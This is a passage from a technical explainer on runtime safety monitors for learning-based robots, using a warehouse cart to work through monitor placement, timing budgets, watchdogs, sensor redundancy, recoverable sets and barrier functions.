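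Sometimes no such rules exist. LAAS-CNRS's *Safety monitors for critical autonomous systems* reports that this often happens because the robot must keep its full range of functions, and describes work on suggesting additional interventions that would resolve the conflict. The laboratory has applied SMOF to a manufacturing robot, an airport maintenance robot and a robot that feeds livestock. In the warehouse, the engineers could give the fire-door rule priority, let the cart sound a horn to clear its path, or ban carts from the area in front of the door. The ban would keep the two rules from conflicting, but the cart would have to take a longer route on every trip.

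## Where to run the monitor on an edge device

The cart's rules use only two readings, one formula and one counter every 50 ms. Almost any processor can handle that, so engineers choose where to run the monitor based on two other requirements. No drive command should reach the motors without going through the monitor, and no fault in the learned software should be able to stop, delay or alter the monitor. If the monitor only sends a stop request to the program that runs the network, a crash of that program also leaves the monitor unable to stop the cart.

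### Six possible places

Four of the six usual places to run the monitor can be on the same chip as the network. The AMD Zynq UltraScale+ that Nesti and colleagues used for their inverted pendulum has four application cores, two Cortex-R5 cores for real-time work, and programmable logic, which engineers can configure as a circuit for one task.

| Place | What it separates | What remains shared | Main cost |
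|---|---|---|---|
| Process beside the model | Program memory | Operating system, processor, memory chips, clock, power | Almost none |
| Separate virtual machine | Operating system, processor cores, assigned memory and devices | Hypervisor, memory chips, clock, power, heat | Configuration work; part of the processor and memory |
| Dedicated safety core | Processor, often with a small memory of its own | Power, heat, often the clock and main memory | A second set of development tools; little memory |
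| Programmable logic | The whole computation | Power, heat, often the clock | Specialist design work; slow to change |
| Second board | Processor, memory, clock, voltage regulators | Battery, some cables | Space, weight, energy, wiring |
| Remote server | The entire computer and its power supply | The cart's radio and whatever passes on the command | A network link with no guaranteed delay |

In every row, the sensors are also shared unless the engineers give the monitor its own, as they did with the cart's laser scanner.

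Running the monitor as a separate process on the same processor as the model is the cheapest option, and a monitor as light as Yang and Wang's hardly slows the model down. The operating system keeps the two programs out of each other's memory, but if the operating system crashes, both stop. The model can also occupy the processor just when a check is due. This arrangement is reasonable for a prototype or a logger, but poor for a monitor that is the only component able to stop the cart.

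A dedicated core removes the competition for processor time. Some chips run two such cores in lockstep, where both execute the same instructions and a circuit compares the results. Lockstep detects random hardware faults but not programming errors, because both cores run the same faulty code. Programmable logic also removes the operating system, and a calculation takes a fixed number of clock cycles. Nesti and colleagues used it to read the pendulum's position sensors 16,000 times a second. However, engineers have to change the circuit and verify it again whenever a safety rule changes.

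Nesti and colleagues argue against separate boards for machines with tight limits on size, weight and power, because the boards duplicate hardware. This objection is strong for a small drone, but a cart that carries pallets usually has room for a microcontroller board the size of a playing card. The cart's monitor also needs little computation, so a second board is probably the easiest choice to defend. The two boards still share a battery, and both may restart together if the motors draw enough current to make the voltage collapse. The cart therefore needs brakes that engage when they lose power.

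### Two domains on one chip

When there is no room for a second board, or the monitor needs the network's data at a high rate, a hypervisor can divide one chip between the monitor and the network. A hypervisor is a program that runs several operating systems on one computer and controls which hardware each can use. Nesti and colleagues used CLARE, a type-1 hypervisor, which runs on the hardware with no ordinary operating system underneath.

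The system had two parts, the rich domain and the safe domain. The rich domain ran Linux and the neural network on three processor cores with 2 GB of memory. The safe domain ran the monitor and the fallback on one core with 256 MB of memory, using Erika3, a small operating system for tasks with deadlines. CLARE gave each domain its own cores, memory areas and devices, divided the cache (the fast memory near the processor) between them, and reserved a share of the memory traffic for each.

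On the pendulum, the rich domain had no access to the sensors or the motor. Each control cycle worked as follows:

1. The safe domain reads the sensors, computes the state of the machine and writes it to a port, a small area of memory for messages to the rich domain.
2. A Linux program that keeps polling this port picks up the state and runs the network.
3. The program writes the network's command to a second port.
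4. The safe domain reads the command and sends the motor either this command or the fallback's, depending on the monitor's decision.

The second port holds only the latest command. If the network froze, its last command would stay there, and the motor could keep executing it. The monitor therefore checks that the message is fresh and that the state is safe. If Linux misses a deadline, the monitor switches to the fallback. Late output from the network reduces performance but doesn't delay the safe domain.

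The control task ran every 4 ms and the monitor every 2 ms, with a higher priority. Nesti and colleagues measured each step in 10,000 samples:

| Step | Shortest (µs) | Longest (µs) |
|---|---|---|
| Read the sensors | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Write the state for the network | 1.7 | 3.7 |
| Read the network's command | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| Compute how close the state is to instability | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Decide which controller is in charge | 0.1 | 3.1 |
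| Full path through Linux and the network and back | 289 | 3,976 |

The longest times for the first five steps add up to about 13 µs, or 0.3% of the control period. The path through Linux took up to 3,976 µs, nearly 14 times its minimum. This just fits into the 4,000 µs period, but a 1% longer time would have missed the deadline.

These are measured maxima, not proven worst cases. At one sample every 4 ms, 10,000 samples cover 40 s of operation, while an eight-hour shift contains 7.2 million cycles. Even if the samples were independent, finding no late answers in 10,000 would be consistent with a true rate of up to 3 in 10,000, or about 2,000 late answers per shift. The freshness check makes such a rate tolerable; without it, the design would depend on a margin of 24 µs.

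The neural network also had only 769 parameters and ran on ordinary processor cores. Nesti and colleagues expect larger vision networks to need an accelerator and a new timing analysis, because accelerators shorten the average response time but make individual delays less predictable. Hypervisors also take effort to set up. On the team's rover, the safe domain needed two of the four cores, and the team had to divide the USB and network ports between the domains. Three of the seven authors hold shares in the company that sells CLARE, and the experiments don't compare it with another hypervisor. But they show that a small monitor can keep its own timing while a much less predictable program runs on the same chip.

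### A timing budget from sensor to brake

The cart's stopping-distance formula assumes that the brakes take effect no later than 0.25 s after something enters the scanner's view. To justify that number, the engineers list every step between the two events and add up the longest times. For the cart, the list might be:

| Step | Typical (ms) | Worst case (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Wait until the laser beam next sweeps past the person | 25 | 50 |
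| Transfer and filter the scan | 8 | 15 |
| Wait for the monitor's next check | 25 | 50 |
| Run the check | 1 | 5 |
| Send the brake command | 4 | 10 |
| Build up braking force | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 133 | 210 |

Two of the largest entries are waiting times, which a faster processor would not shorten. The scanner and the monitor both work in 50 ms cycles, but their cycles are not synchronised. A person can step into view just after the beam has passed, and the next scan can then arrive just after a check has begun.

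With the typical times, the stopping distance from 2.0 m/s would be 1.60 m instead of the 1.83 m that the formula gives for 0.25 s. A cart with the shorter limit would usually stop in time but would sometimes hit somebody.

The worst case leaves a reserve of 40 ms, and a scanner failure uses most of it. The monitor accepts scans up to 100 ms old. If the scanner fails right after a sweep, the monitor may accept the last scan when it is 100 ms old and reject it only at the next check, 150 ms after the sweep. Somebody who stepped into view right after that sweep has waited 150 ms instead of the 115 ms in the first three rows. This brings the total to 245 ms, which is still within the time allowed. A freshness limit of 150 ms would push the total over.

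A remote server would have to receive the scan and return the command within the same reserve. A good wireless link often manages this, but engineers can't rely on it in a worst-case calculation, because radio interference, a metal rack or a switch between access points can delay a message for an unknown time. During a one-second dropout, a cart at full speed travels 2 m. *SoK* (Wingarz, Lauscher and colleagues, 2024), a survey of security and safety in edge AI, gives broken timing constraints as one reason to process data locally and adds that a central system is a single point of failure. If one server supervised every cart in the warehouse, its failure would affect all of them.

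Engineers can make a lost link safe by having the cart brake whenever the server's messages stop arriving. The cart then relies on its own timer for fast stops, so it still has a local monitor, and it halts at every dropout. A server is better suited to slower decisions, such as closing an aisle or lowering the speed limit of a cart whose brakes are wearing out.

### Memory contention and heat

The 5 ms figure for running a check holds only if nothing else slows the monitor down. On most edge chips, the processor cores, the accelerator and the sensor interfaces share the same memory chips. *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (Grover, Ranjan et al., 2026), a survey of large models on robots, gives the memory bandwidth of such chips as 25–204 GB per second. It discusses a robot-control model with 7 billion parameters that occupies about 14 GB. The whole model must be read from memory for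 each piece of output, which takes at least 69 ms even at the highest bandwidth. Checks are only 50 ms apart, so if the cart ran this model, every check would compete with it for memory bandwidth.

Average load is a poor guide to these delays because cameras and other devices write data directly into memory in bursts, and the hardware often gives them priority. A calculation can therefore stall even when the memory has enough bandwidth on average. Grover and colleagues report that some robot controllers fall from about 30 outputs per second when run alone to 6–12 with realistic sensor traffic. They also report irregular delays of 10–40 ms in the software that passes messages between a robot's programs. A single 40 ms delay ahead of the cart's monitor would use up the whole reserve.

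Thermal throttling acts more slowly. Grover and colleagues cite throughput losses of up to 60% compared with the same system when cold. At 40% of its original speed, a 5 ms check takes 12.5 ms. The network can slow the monitor this way even if they run on separate cores, because the whole chip heats up and the cores that handle sensing and control may throttle too. A ten-minute test on a cart that starts cold would not show the problem.

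The survey's figures come from studies of different boards and workloads, so they indicate how large the effects can be but don't predict them for a particular cart. The cart's engineers have to measure their own system with the chip hot, all sensors on and the network at full load. If the monitor's program and data fit into memory that only its core uses, the engineers can put them there to keep the network's memory traffic from delaying the calculation. Where the memory has to be shared, a reserved share of bandwidth, as on CLARE, limits the delay. To account for heat, the engineers can calculate the budget at the lowest clock speed the chip selects. Running the monitor on a second board with its own memory avoids most of these problems.

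### When the monitor itself stops

A monitor can crash or hang. The usual protection is a watchdog, a hardware timer that triggers a fixed reaction unless the monitor resets it in time. On many small computers that reaction is a restart. A restart alone isn't enough on the cart, because the motors may keep following their last command while the monitor starts up. The watchdog first has to cut power to the motors and the current that holds the brakes open, and it can restart the monitor once the cart has stopped.

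The watchdog's waiting time has to fit into the timing budget. Suppose the monitor completes a check and then hangs. If a scan showing a person arrived just too late for that check, the person may already have been in view for 65 ms. The check takes up to 5 ms to finish and reset the watchdog. If the watchdog expires 100 ms later and acts directly on the brakes, which need 80 ms, the total is 250 ms, exactly the limit. With a waiting time of 200 ms, the cart would travel another 20 cm before the brakes took effect.

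The monitor should reset the watchdog timer only at the end of a complete check, after it has read new data, evaluated the rules and sent its command. If a separate periodic routine resets the timer, the resets can continue while the safety check hangs. The watchdog needs its own clock, because a failure of a shared clock would stop both the monitor and the timer. Some watchdogs also react to resets that come too early, which can happen when a program is stuck in a short loop. At the start of each shift, the monitor can withhold one reset to confirm that the brakes close.

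Cutting the power is the right reaction only where standing still is a safe state. A drone would fall, so its watchdog has to hand control to another controller on separate hardware. On Nesti and colleagues' platform, CLARE can shut down a virtual machine that behaves abnormally and restore a clean copy. This works for the rich domain because the fallback can control the machine in the meantime. But if the safe domain fails, the machine loses both the monitor and the fallback that would take over. The team's experiments didn't include that failure.

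### Sensors that fail together

Running the monitor and the network on separate processors does not protect against a faulty sensor if both rely on its measurements. On the pendulum, the safe domain computed the state from the pendulum's position sensors and passed it to the network. A faulty sensor would therefore have given the network, the monitor and the fallback an incorrect state. Nesti and colleagues did not study sensor faults, but they recommend a separate detector for them.

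A shared cause can make two sensors fail together much more often than they would by chance. Suppose two distance sensors each fail in 1 of every 1,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour about once in a million hours. But if 5% of the failures have a cause that affects both sensors, such as a loose power connector or dust on a common window, they fail together about once in 20,000 hours, or 50 times as often. Adding a second window or using a different type of sensor reduces this rate, while improving the sensors hardly helps past a certain point.

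A monitor with redundant sensors also needs a way to choose between them when they disagree. In *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, Al-Eryani (2026) studies a demanding version of this problem in mobile phone networks. A learned program distributes traffic among radio cells, and a Simplex-style monitor switches to a fallback before a cell is overloaded. Some of the monitor's measurements come from phones, which an attacker can own. Most guarantees for Simplex assume that the monitor knows the true state or that its measurement errors are random with a known rate. Al-Eryani asks when the monitor can still evaluate its switching condition if an attacker chooses the errors.

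Suppose an attacker controls up to *q* measurement channels, and the monitor has no information about which ones. The monitor must guarantee safety without interfering with the learned program while the system is well within its limits. Al-Eryani proves that this is possible if and only if removing any 2*q* channels leaves enough to determine the state. The monitor needs only the quantities that appear in the safety condition, not the whole state.

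The cart illustrates the factor of two. If it has two distance sensors that read 1.0 m and 3.0 m, and either could be wrong, no calculation can determine which is correct. With three sensors, two correct ones outvote the third. Tolerating one corrupted channel therefore requires three channels in total, so that one remains after two are removed.

A monitor with too few channels risks either missing a danger or triggering needlessly. Al-Eryani simulated a ring of six cells with eight channels, which can tolerate one corrupted channel, and let the attacker control two. One monitor chose a single state consistent with the measurements, and the attacker could influence the choice. The true load left the safe range at step 16 and reached about 53 times the limit, but the monitor never triggered. A second monitor triggered as soon as any consistent state was too close to the limit. It kept the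 system safe, with a peak load of 58% of the limit, but the attacker could force it to switch to the fallback at will. For the cart, the second strategy means always using the shorter of the two distances. The cart then stays safe as long as one sensor is correct, but a broken sensor that reports 0.3 m will stop it in an empty aisle.

Adding one trusted channel can sharply increase the number of corrupted channels a system can tolerate. The simulated network tolerated one corrupted channel when it had two measurements that the attacker couldn't influence. With three, the trusted measurements determined the state by themselves, so all six phone-based channels could be corrupt. The cart's laser scanner is likewise enough by itself if the engineers have good grounds to trust it. In that case, no number of distances estimated from camera images adds to the guarantee.

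The proof assumes that the system follows a known linear model, the measurements have no noise, the monitor reacts without delay, and the attacker always corrupts the same channels. The "only if" part also requires that the learned program can steer the system into the states that the attack hides. None of the simplifications holds exactly on a cart whose brakes need up to a quarter of a second. Al-Eryani shows that with limited noise the second strategy remains safe but needs a wider gap between normal operation and the trigger. If the cart's one reliable sensor can be wrong by 3 cm in either direction, the possible distances span up to 6 cm, so the gap has to be at least that wide. A companion manuscript covers the effect of delay.

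The number of tolerable channels is also sensitive to small errors in the model. When Al-Eryani estimated the model from simulated data, an error of about 0.14% raised the calculated number from one to three, although the system had not changed. He recommends reporting any such number together with the smallest margin that counts as observable. The evidence is limited to proofs and simulations in a single-author preprint, with no trial on a real network.

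The condition is stricter than necessary for ordinary faults, such as a dusty sensor, which rarely produce the most misleading values possible. It is still a useful way to count sensors, provided that engineers count sensors that can fail from the same cause as one. A system with three identical scanners can tolerate one independent failure, but not a software bug that all three share.

### A proposed safety layer inside the chip package

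*3D Guard-Layer* (Kurshan, Xie and Franzon, 2025) proposes a seventh place for the monitor, in a second layer of silicon on top of the AI chip or next to it on a shared silicon base. Many short connections would let this layer read the temperature, power use and activity of individual parts of the chip in more detail than a monitor on another board could. For example, an image with hidden instructions might cause unusual activity in the part of the chip that processes images. The layer would also contain "shadow" models that repeat the main model's work and take over if the main model appears compromised, and software agents for monitoring, failover and regulatory compliance.

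Kurshan and colleagues present diagrams and pseudocode for the design but no prototype, and they report no detection rate, false-alarm rate or response time. Their only numbers are estimates of area and cost. Three of the four arrangements need no connections that pass through a chip. In the fourth, up to 100,000 such connections would occupy at most 0.47% of the area of the commercial chips they examined.

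That percentage appears to cover only the connections, each 3 µm across. At the assumed spacing of 10 µm, 100,000 of them spread over 10 mm², which is 6.7% of the smallest chip. The real loss of area depends on how much circuitry fits between them. The estimated increase in manufacturing cost ranges from 3.75% for mid-range and expensive systems to nearly 60% for the cheapest.

A stacked layer would share a package with the chip it monitors, so the two would heat up together. The shadow models, which Kurshan and colleagues want to keep learning during operation, would also be much harder to verify than a small fixed program. On the cart, such a layer might detect abnormal computation in the network, but it would still need the laser scanner to measure the distance to a person.

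## Predicting whether a safe action is still available

The monitor's place and timing budget determine how quickly it can act, but on every pass it also has to decide whether to act. The slowing rule can't settle this, because the cart could obey it and still hit someone walking towards it. The decision depends on whether the fallback, braking, could still prevent a collision after the network controls the cart for one more period. The monitor may leave the network in control while this is true, even if the network is driving badly, but it has to brake once waiting another period would make a collision possible.

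### The recoverable set and the switching condition

The state of a machine is the list of quantities that determine what it can do next. For the cart, the speed and the distance to the nearest thing ahead are enough. The recoverable set contains every state from which the fallback, if it took over now, would keep the machine safe. A cart 2 m from an approaching person is in the set at 0.5 m/s and outside it at 2.0 m/s. Better brakes would enlarge the set. Because the set depends only on the machine, its surroundings and the fallback, engineers can work it out without understanding the network.

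Let *R* be the recoverable set and *x* the current state. The switching condition is:

keep the network in control only if every state that *x* could turn into before the monitor's next chance to intervene lies in *R*

This condition keeps the cart safe for as long as it operates, provided it starts in *R*. On each pass, if the condition holds, the next state will be in *R*. If the condition fails, the fallback takes over and can still succeed, because the previous pass confirmed that the present state would be in *R*. Checking only the present state is not enough, since one bad command could carry the cart out of *R* before the next check.

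Engineers rarely know *R* exactly, so they use an estimate. If the estimate is too small, the monitor raises false alarms in states where the fallback would still have worked. If it is too large, the monitor misses hazards and leaves the network in control until the fallback can no longer help.

### The cart's protective distance

The cart is simple enough to work out the recoverable set by hand. In the worst case, a person walks straight at the cart at 1.6 m/s and keeps walking until it has stopped. With speed *v*, delay *t*, deceleration *a* and the person's speed *w*, the cart needs *t* + *v*/*a* to stop, and the person walks during all of that time. The engineers add the cart's own travel and 0.1 m for measurement error:

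protective distance = *w* × (*t* + *v*/*a*) + *v* × *t* + *v*² / (2*a*) + 0.1 m

| Cart's speed | Person's travel | Cart's reaction travel | Braking distance | Measurement error | Protective distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m/s | 2.53 m | 0.50 m | 1.33 m | 0.10 m | 4.47 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 1.47 m | 0.25 m | 0.33 m | 0.10 m | 2.15 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.93 m | 0.13 m | 0.08 m | 0.10 m | 1.24 m |

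(The parts in the top row add up to 4.46 m because of rounding.) The person's travel is the largest part in every row, so slowing the cart from 2.0 to 1.0 m/s cuts the protective distance by only about half, although it cuts the cart's stopping distance by more than two thirds.

The timing budget includes a full wait for the monitor's next check, so the 0.25 s delay already allows for one more period under the network's control.

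The formula also assumes that the cart doesn't speed up during the delay. Suppose the cart is moving at 1.0 m/s and the network commands an acceleration of 1.0 m/s². By the time the brakes take hold, the cart could be moving at 1.25 m/s, and it would need 2.64 m instead of 2.15 m. The monitor must either use the highest speed the cart could reach during the delay or block acceleration when someone is near.

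The safety rules for industrial robots contain almost the same sum. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* quotes it from ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robots that share a workspace with people:

*S*p = *S*h + *S*r + *S*s + *C* + *Z*d + *Z*r

*S*h is the distance the person travels, *S*r is the distance the robot travels while reacting, and *S*s is the robot's stopping distance. *C*, the intrusion distance, is how far a body part can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it. *Z*d and *Z*r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main robot standard, has absorbed much of this specification.

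The comparison shows a weakness in the cart's formula, which allows only 0.1 m for the last three terms together. The laser scans at ankle height, but a person leaning forward with an outstretched arm can be much closer to the cart than their ankles are. On a real cart, *C* would have to cover that reach.

The speed assumed for the person also needs a justification. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) cites ISO 13855, which sets 1.6 m/s for a walking person and 2.0 m/s for a reaching hand or arm. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumes a human speed of only 0.8 m/s around a small robot arm, because of the size of the workspace. That assumption is hard to defend in a warehouse aisle, where people have room to walk at full speed.

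Hartmann and colleagues point out that Part 1 of ISO 10218 excludes applications on mobile platforms. Driverless trucks have their own standard, ISO 3691-4:2023. According to ANSI, the American standards institute, this standard requires brakes that can stop the truck within the operating range of its person detection, so the range limits the speed. If the cart's scanner detected dark trousers reliably only up to 3 m, the protective-distance formula would allow at most 1.4 m/s, no matter how well the brakes worked at 2.0 m/s.

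### Cautious and optimistic assumptions

Most people in an aisle are not walking towards the cart. If someone is standing at a shelf, 1.93 m would be enough for the cart to stop from full speed with the same margin, but the monitor intervenes at 4.47 m because the person might start walking. The scanner can't tell people from pallets, so the monitor intervenes for pallets too. In an aisle with something standing in the way every 4 m, the cart would never reach full speed. These interventions happen because the monitor is designed for a worst case that seldom occurs, not because it is faulty.

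An optimistic assumption is harder to notice because it has no visible effect until the rare case occurs. Suppose worn brakes achieve only 1.2 m/s² instead of 1.5. The protective distance at full speed grows from 4.47 to 5.33 m, but the monitor still uses the old value and brakes at 4.47 m. If the person keeps walking, the cart is still moving at about 0.5 m/s when it hits them. The log shows a prompt intervention even though the cart hit someone, and every component has done what its designers intended.

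Several small changes can add up in the same way. In an example from *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026), a robot needs a separation of 1.90 m. If its reaction slows by 60 ms, its braking deceleration drops to 1.2 m/s² and its sensor uncertainty grows by 0.10 m, the required separation rises to about 2.86 m. The weaker braking adds 0.70 m, the slower reaction 0.156 m and the sensor uncertainty 0.10 m. A measured distance of 2.5 m would meet the old requirement but fall about 0.36 m short of the new one. The paper recommends using operational measurements, with their uncertainty, to check validated limits instead of inserting each new reading into the formula as if it were exact.

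For some machines, even the stopping time is uncertain. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* explains that a walking robot's stopping time depends on its balance controller and on where the robot is in its stride. The study can therefore give only a bound based on the longest stop measured, not a certified distance.

### An ellipsoid inside the recoverable set

The cart's formula works because stopping involves only a few quantities that change predictably. Predicting whether the fallback will still work is harder for a machine that has to keep its balance. Nesti and colleagues' pendulum is a rod that stands upright at the end of a horizontal arm, which a motor turns. Its state consists of two angles and the speeds at which they change, and whether the fallback can catch a leaning rod depends on all four together. For example, a rod that is already swinging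 back upright is in less danger than one that leans equally far and is still falling.

An ellipsoid, a stretched sphere around the point of balance, combines the four numbers into a single one:

*x*ᵀ*Px* < 1

Here *x* is the list of deviations from balance, and *P* is a fixed table of weights, four by four for the pendulum. The entries that link an angle with its speed distinguish the rod that is swinging back from the one that is falling. For a machine whose behaviour under the fallback follows a linear equation, d*x*/d*t* = *Ax*, engineers can choose a positive-definite table *Q*, such as the identity matrix, and solve

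*A*ᵀ*P* + *PA* = −*Q*

for *P*. The value of *x*ᵀ*Px* then falls steadily under the fallback, so a machine that starts inside the ellipsoid stays inside and returns to balance. Real machines follow a linear equation only approximately, so engineers also have to limit the ellipsoid's size to the region where the fallback still works. The check itself is very cheap. With *n* quantities it takes *n*² + *n* multiplications, or 20 for the pendulum.

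Nesti and colleagues used an optimisation method to find the largest such ellipsoid for their fallback. They call *x*ᵀ*Px* the instability index. It is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the ellipsoid. When it reached 1, for example after a push, the monitor disconnected the neural network and the fallback steadied the rod. The network regained control only when the index had dropped below 0.1, a value they chose by experiment to prevent rapid switching. Because the index grows with the square of the deviations, the deviations at 0.1 are about a third as large as at the edge in the same direction.

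A state inside the ellipsoid is dangerous if the fallback cannot recover it. Nesti and colleagues looked for such states by repeatedly sampling the ellipsoid's boundary in simulation while varying the model's parameters by 5%, and found none. They concluded that the ellipsoid is much smaller than the true recoverable set, but they say that sampling gives no absolute guarantee. Varying the parameters also accounts only for small errors in the equations' numbers, not for effects that the equations leave out. The method doesn't scale well. A full grid with 40 values for each quantity has 2.6 million points for a machine with four quantities and 6.6 trillion for one with eight.

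The experiment also omitted the one-step prediction that the theory requires. The monitor checked whether the pendulum's present state was inside the ellipsoid, instead of predicting the next state and checking that. A wrong command from the network could therefore push the next state out of the ellipsoid and even out of the true recoverable set. Nesti and colleagues left the prediction out because time and computing resources were tight and the ellipsoid was so conservative. The problem never occurred in their experiments, but they advise designers to account for it. A safeguard that needs less computation would be to switch at an index well below 1, leaving a gap too wide for any single command to carry the pendulum across.

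### Computing reachable sets

An ellipsoid is symmetrical, while the recoverable set of a real machine can have any shape. It would be a poor fit for the cart, whose recoverable set has no centre and extends to any distance. Reachability analysis avoids a fixed shape. From the present state, the monitor computes every state that the machine could reach within a time *T*, and leaves the network in control only if

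Reach(*x*, *T*) ⊆ *R*

which means that all of these states are recoverable.

Suppose the cart is moving at 1.0 m/s and a person is 3.0 m away. Over the next 0.25 s, the network might accelerate the cart at 1.0 m/s² or brake it at 1.5 m/s², and the person might walk toward or away from the cart at up to 1.6 m/s. The cart's speed will then be between 0.63 and 1.25 m/s, and its distance from the person between 2.32 and 3.20 m. The worst combination is 1.25 m/s at 2.32 m. If the brakes take hold at that moment, the cart needs 1.95 m to stop safely, including the person's travel and the margin, so the network can stay in control.

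The two ranges form a box that also contains impossible combinations. The cart can't be at 3.20 m and moving at 1.25 m/s, because a cart that accelerated has also travelled further. If the monitor calculates the next step from the whole box, it includes results of states that can't occur, and the error grows with each step, which engineers call the wrapping effect. Eventually the predicted set includes a dangerous state that the real machine could never reach, and the monitor intervenes unnecessarily.

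More flexible shapes follow the true set more closely but take longer to compute. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* reports that tight calculations for nonlinear machines are usually too demanding to run during operation, and that the monitor has no result if a calculation overruns its period. Engineers can instead compute the set at design time and store it. For the delivery robot in that study, this took a laptop about 100 minutes for each version of the fallback. The cart can do its small calculation during operation because the worst corner of the box is obvious in advance, which is usually not the case for a drone in gusty wind.

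### Barrier functions

A switching monitor lets the network do anything until the last moment and then takes over completely. A control barrier function restricts the network gradually. Engineers define a function *h* that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge, and they allow only commands for which

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*γh*

The constant *γ* determines how quickly the machine may approach the edge. When the machine is far from the edge, *h* is large and may fall quickly. Near the edge, *h* may fall only slowly, and at the edge it must not fall at all.

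For the cart, *h* can be the measured distance minus the protective distance. With *γ* = 2 per second, a speed of 1.0 m/s and a person approaching at 1.6 m/s, the condition gives these limits:

| Distance to the person | *h* | What the network may do |
|---|---|---|
| 4.15 m | 2.0 m | Accelerate at up to 0.7 m/s² |
| 2.65 m | 0.5 m | Brake at 0.8 m/s² or harder |
| 2.15 m | 0 m | Brake at 1.3 m/s² or harder |

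The cart can brake at up to 1.5 m/s², so every row has a permitted command. If it could brake at only 1.2 m/s², the last row would have none. Engineers have to rule out such cases when they design *h*, but nobody has a general method for doing this for a complicated machine with limited actuators.

During operation, a safety filter looks for the permitted command closest to the network's. If the command enters the equations of motion linearly, this is a small optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. Otherwise, it is hard to guarantee that the filter finds an answer in time. Small measurement errors near the edge of the safe region can also make the filter switch on and off rapidly, which wears out the motors and brakes. Some engineers train a neural network to serve as *h*, and *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) presents a way to test during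 operation whether the learned function is still valid.

Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, used a barrier to reduce the false alarms of the separation rule for a robot arm that moved objects back and forth near a person. Their baseline was the conventional rule, which assumes that the person approaches at a constant speed, 1.6 m/s in their settings. With a reaction time of 0.15 s, braking at 2.5 m/s² and a margin of 0.25 m, this rule lets the arm approach at 1 m/s only if the person is at least 1.48 m away, which is far for someone who has to work beside it.

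Parma and colleagues instead estimated the person's actual speed and acceleration and calculated the smallest distance there would be between the arm and the person while the arm braked. Their barrier *h*, updated 500 times a second, was this distance minus the margin. If the filter found no permitted command, the arm braked as hard as it could.

In simulations of 15,000 s with the same recorded human movements, the arm completed 41 laps of the task under the conventional rule and 994 under a filter with the new barrier. Better prediction accounts for only part of the improvement, because the filter could also move the arm off its path to avoid the person, while the conventional rule could only slow it down. These detours are also hazardous if the arm hits a fixture or surprises the person. A second version of the filter, which kept the arm within a corridor around its path and adjusted its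 speed, reduced the mean path error by 63% in simulation and by about half on the real arm.

The prediction replaces a worst case with an estimate, so its guarantee is weaker. Parma and colleagues assume that the person's acceleration stays constant while the arm brakes, and rely on the margin to absorb any deviation. This assumption is reasonable for an arm that stops within about half a second, but the cart takes up to 1.58 s to stop, which is long enough for someone to turn around and step into its path.

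### Fitting the set to the situation

Part of the caution comes from using one recoverable set for all situations. Suppose the cart brakes at 2.0 m/s² when empty and at 1.5 m/s² only when fully loaded. At full speed, the empty cart needs a protective distance of 3.60 m instead of 4.47 m. With a reliable weight sensor, the monitor could use the shorter distance when the cart returns empty from a delivery.

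*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* does this for a delivery robot that must stay within 1 m of its planned path on a pavement. The fallback is a simple path-following controller, and whether it can bring the robot back depends on how sharply the path bends. At design time, the team divided the possible curvatures into narrow ranges and calculated the recoverable set for each one. During operation, the monitor estimates which ranges the robot could meet before it recovers, and accepts only states that are recoverable in all of them. It therefore doesn't have to allow for hairpin bends when the pavement is straight.

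The team also gave the robot two fallbacks, one at 1.0 m/s with a larger recoverable set and one at 1.5 m/s that usually returned it to the path sooner. In an idealised simulation, the team replaced the network with a path-following controller and reversed the controller's steering for three seconds. With both fallbacks, the monitor could wait until the robot was on average 0.44 m off the path before switching, compared with 0.41 m with only the slower fallback. The gain is small, but it does not reduce safety in the idealised model.

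The experiments on the real robot are more instructive because they test the one-step prediction that Nesti and colleagues omitted. The monitor predicted the state one or more 50 ms control periods ahead and checked whether a fallback could recover it. The table gives the largest distance from the path in each set of tests. A distance above 1 m violates the safety property.

| Periods predicted | Idealised simulation | Simulation with wheel slip and sensor noise | Real robot |
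|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 m | 3.28 m | 11.44 m |
| 5 | – | 1.22 m | 2.31 m |
| 10 | – | 0.89 m | 1.11 m |
| 15 | – | 0.47 m | 0.68 m |

Predicting one period ahead was enough in the idealised simulation, which used the same equations as the team's calculation of the recoverable sets. A real robot's wheels slip and its motors take time to respond, so it keeps moving in the wrong direction after the fallback takes over. Only a prediction of 15 periods, or 0.75 s, kept the real robot within the limit in every configuration. The cart's delay of 0.25 s serves the same purpose. The monitor runs a check every period, but the delay covers five periods because the brakes need that long to take effect.

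The longer prediction compensates for what the equations omit, but the team found its length by trial, so the formal proof no longer covers it. The researchers hope to include slip and motor delays in the design-time calculation instead. They also had a neural network trained on human driving steer the robot along an urban track, with a prediction of 12 periods. In three runs, the robot stayed within 0.41 m of its path, and the fallback took over about once per run, for about a second.

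Most of the computation had been done in advance. The check itself took 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms at worst, on a processor far more powerful than a typical microcontroller.

A monitor that adapts to context also depends on measuring the context correctly. The team estimated the curvature by fitting a circle to nearby points of the path. With many points, the estimate is stable but can miss a sharp bend, and the monitor then uses a recoverable set that is too large. With few points, the estimate is sensitive to noise, and the monitor intervenes needlessly. The cart's weight sensor could cause the same problem. If it failed and reported an empty cart, the monitor would brake 0.87 m too late, so the monitor should always use the set for a full load when the reading is missing or doubtful.

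### Forecasting a safety measure

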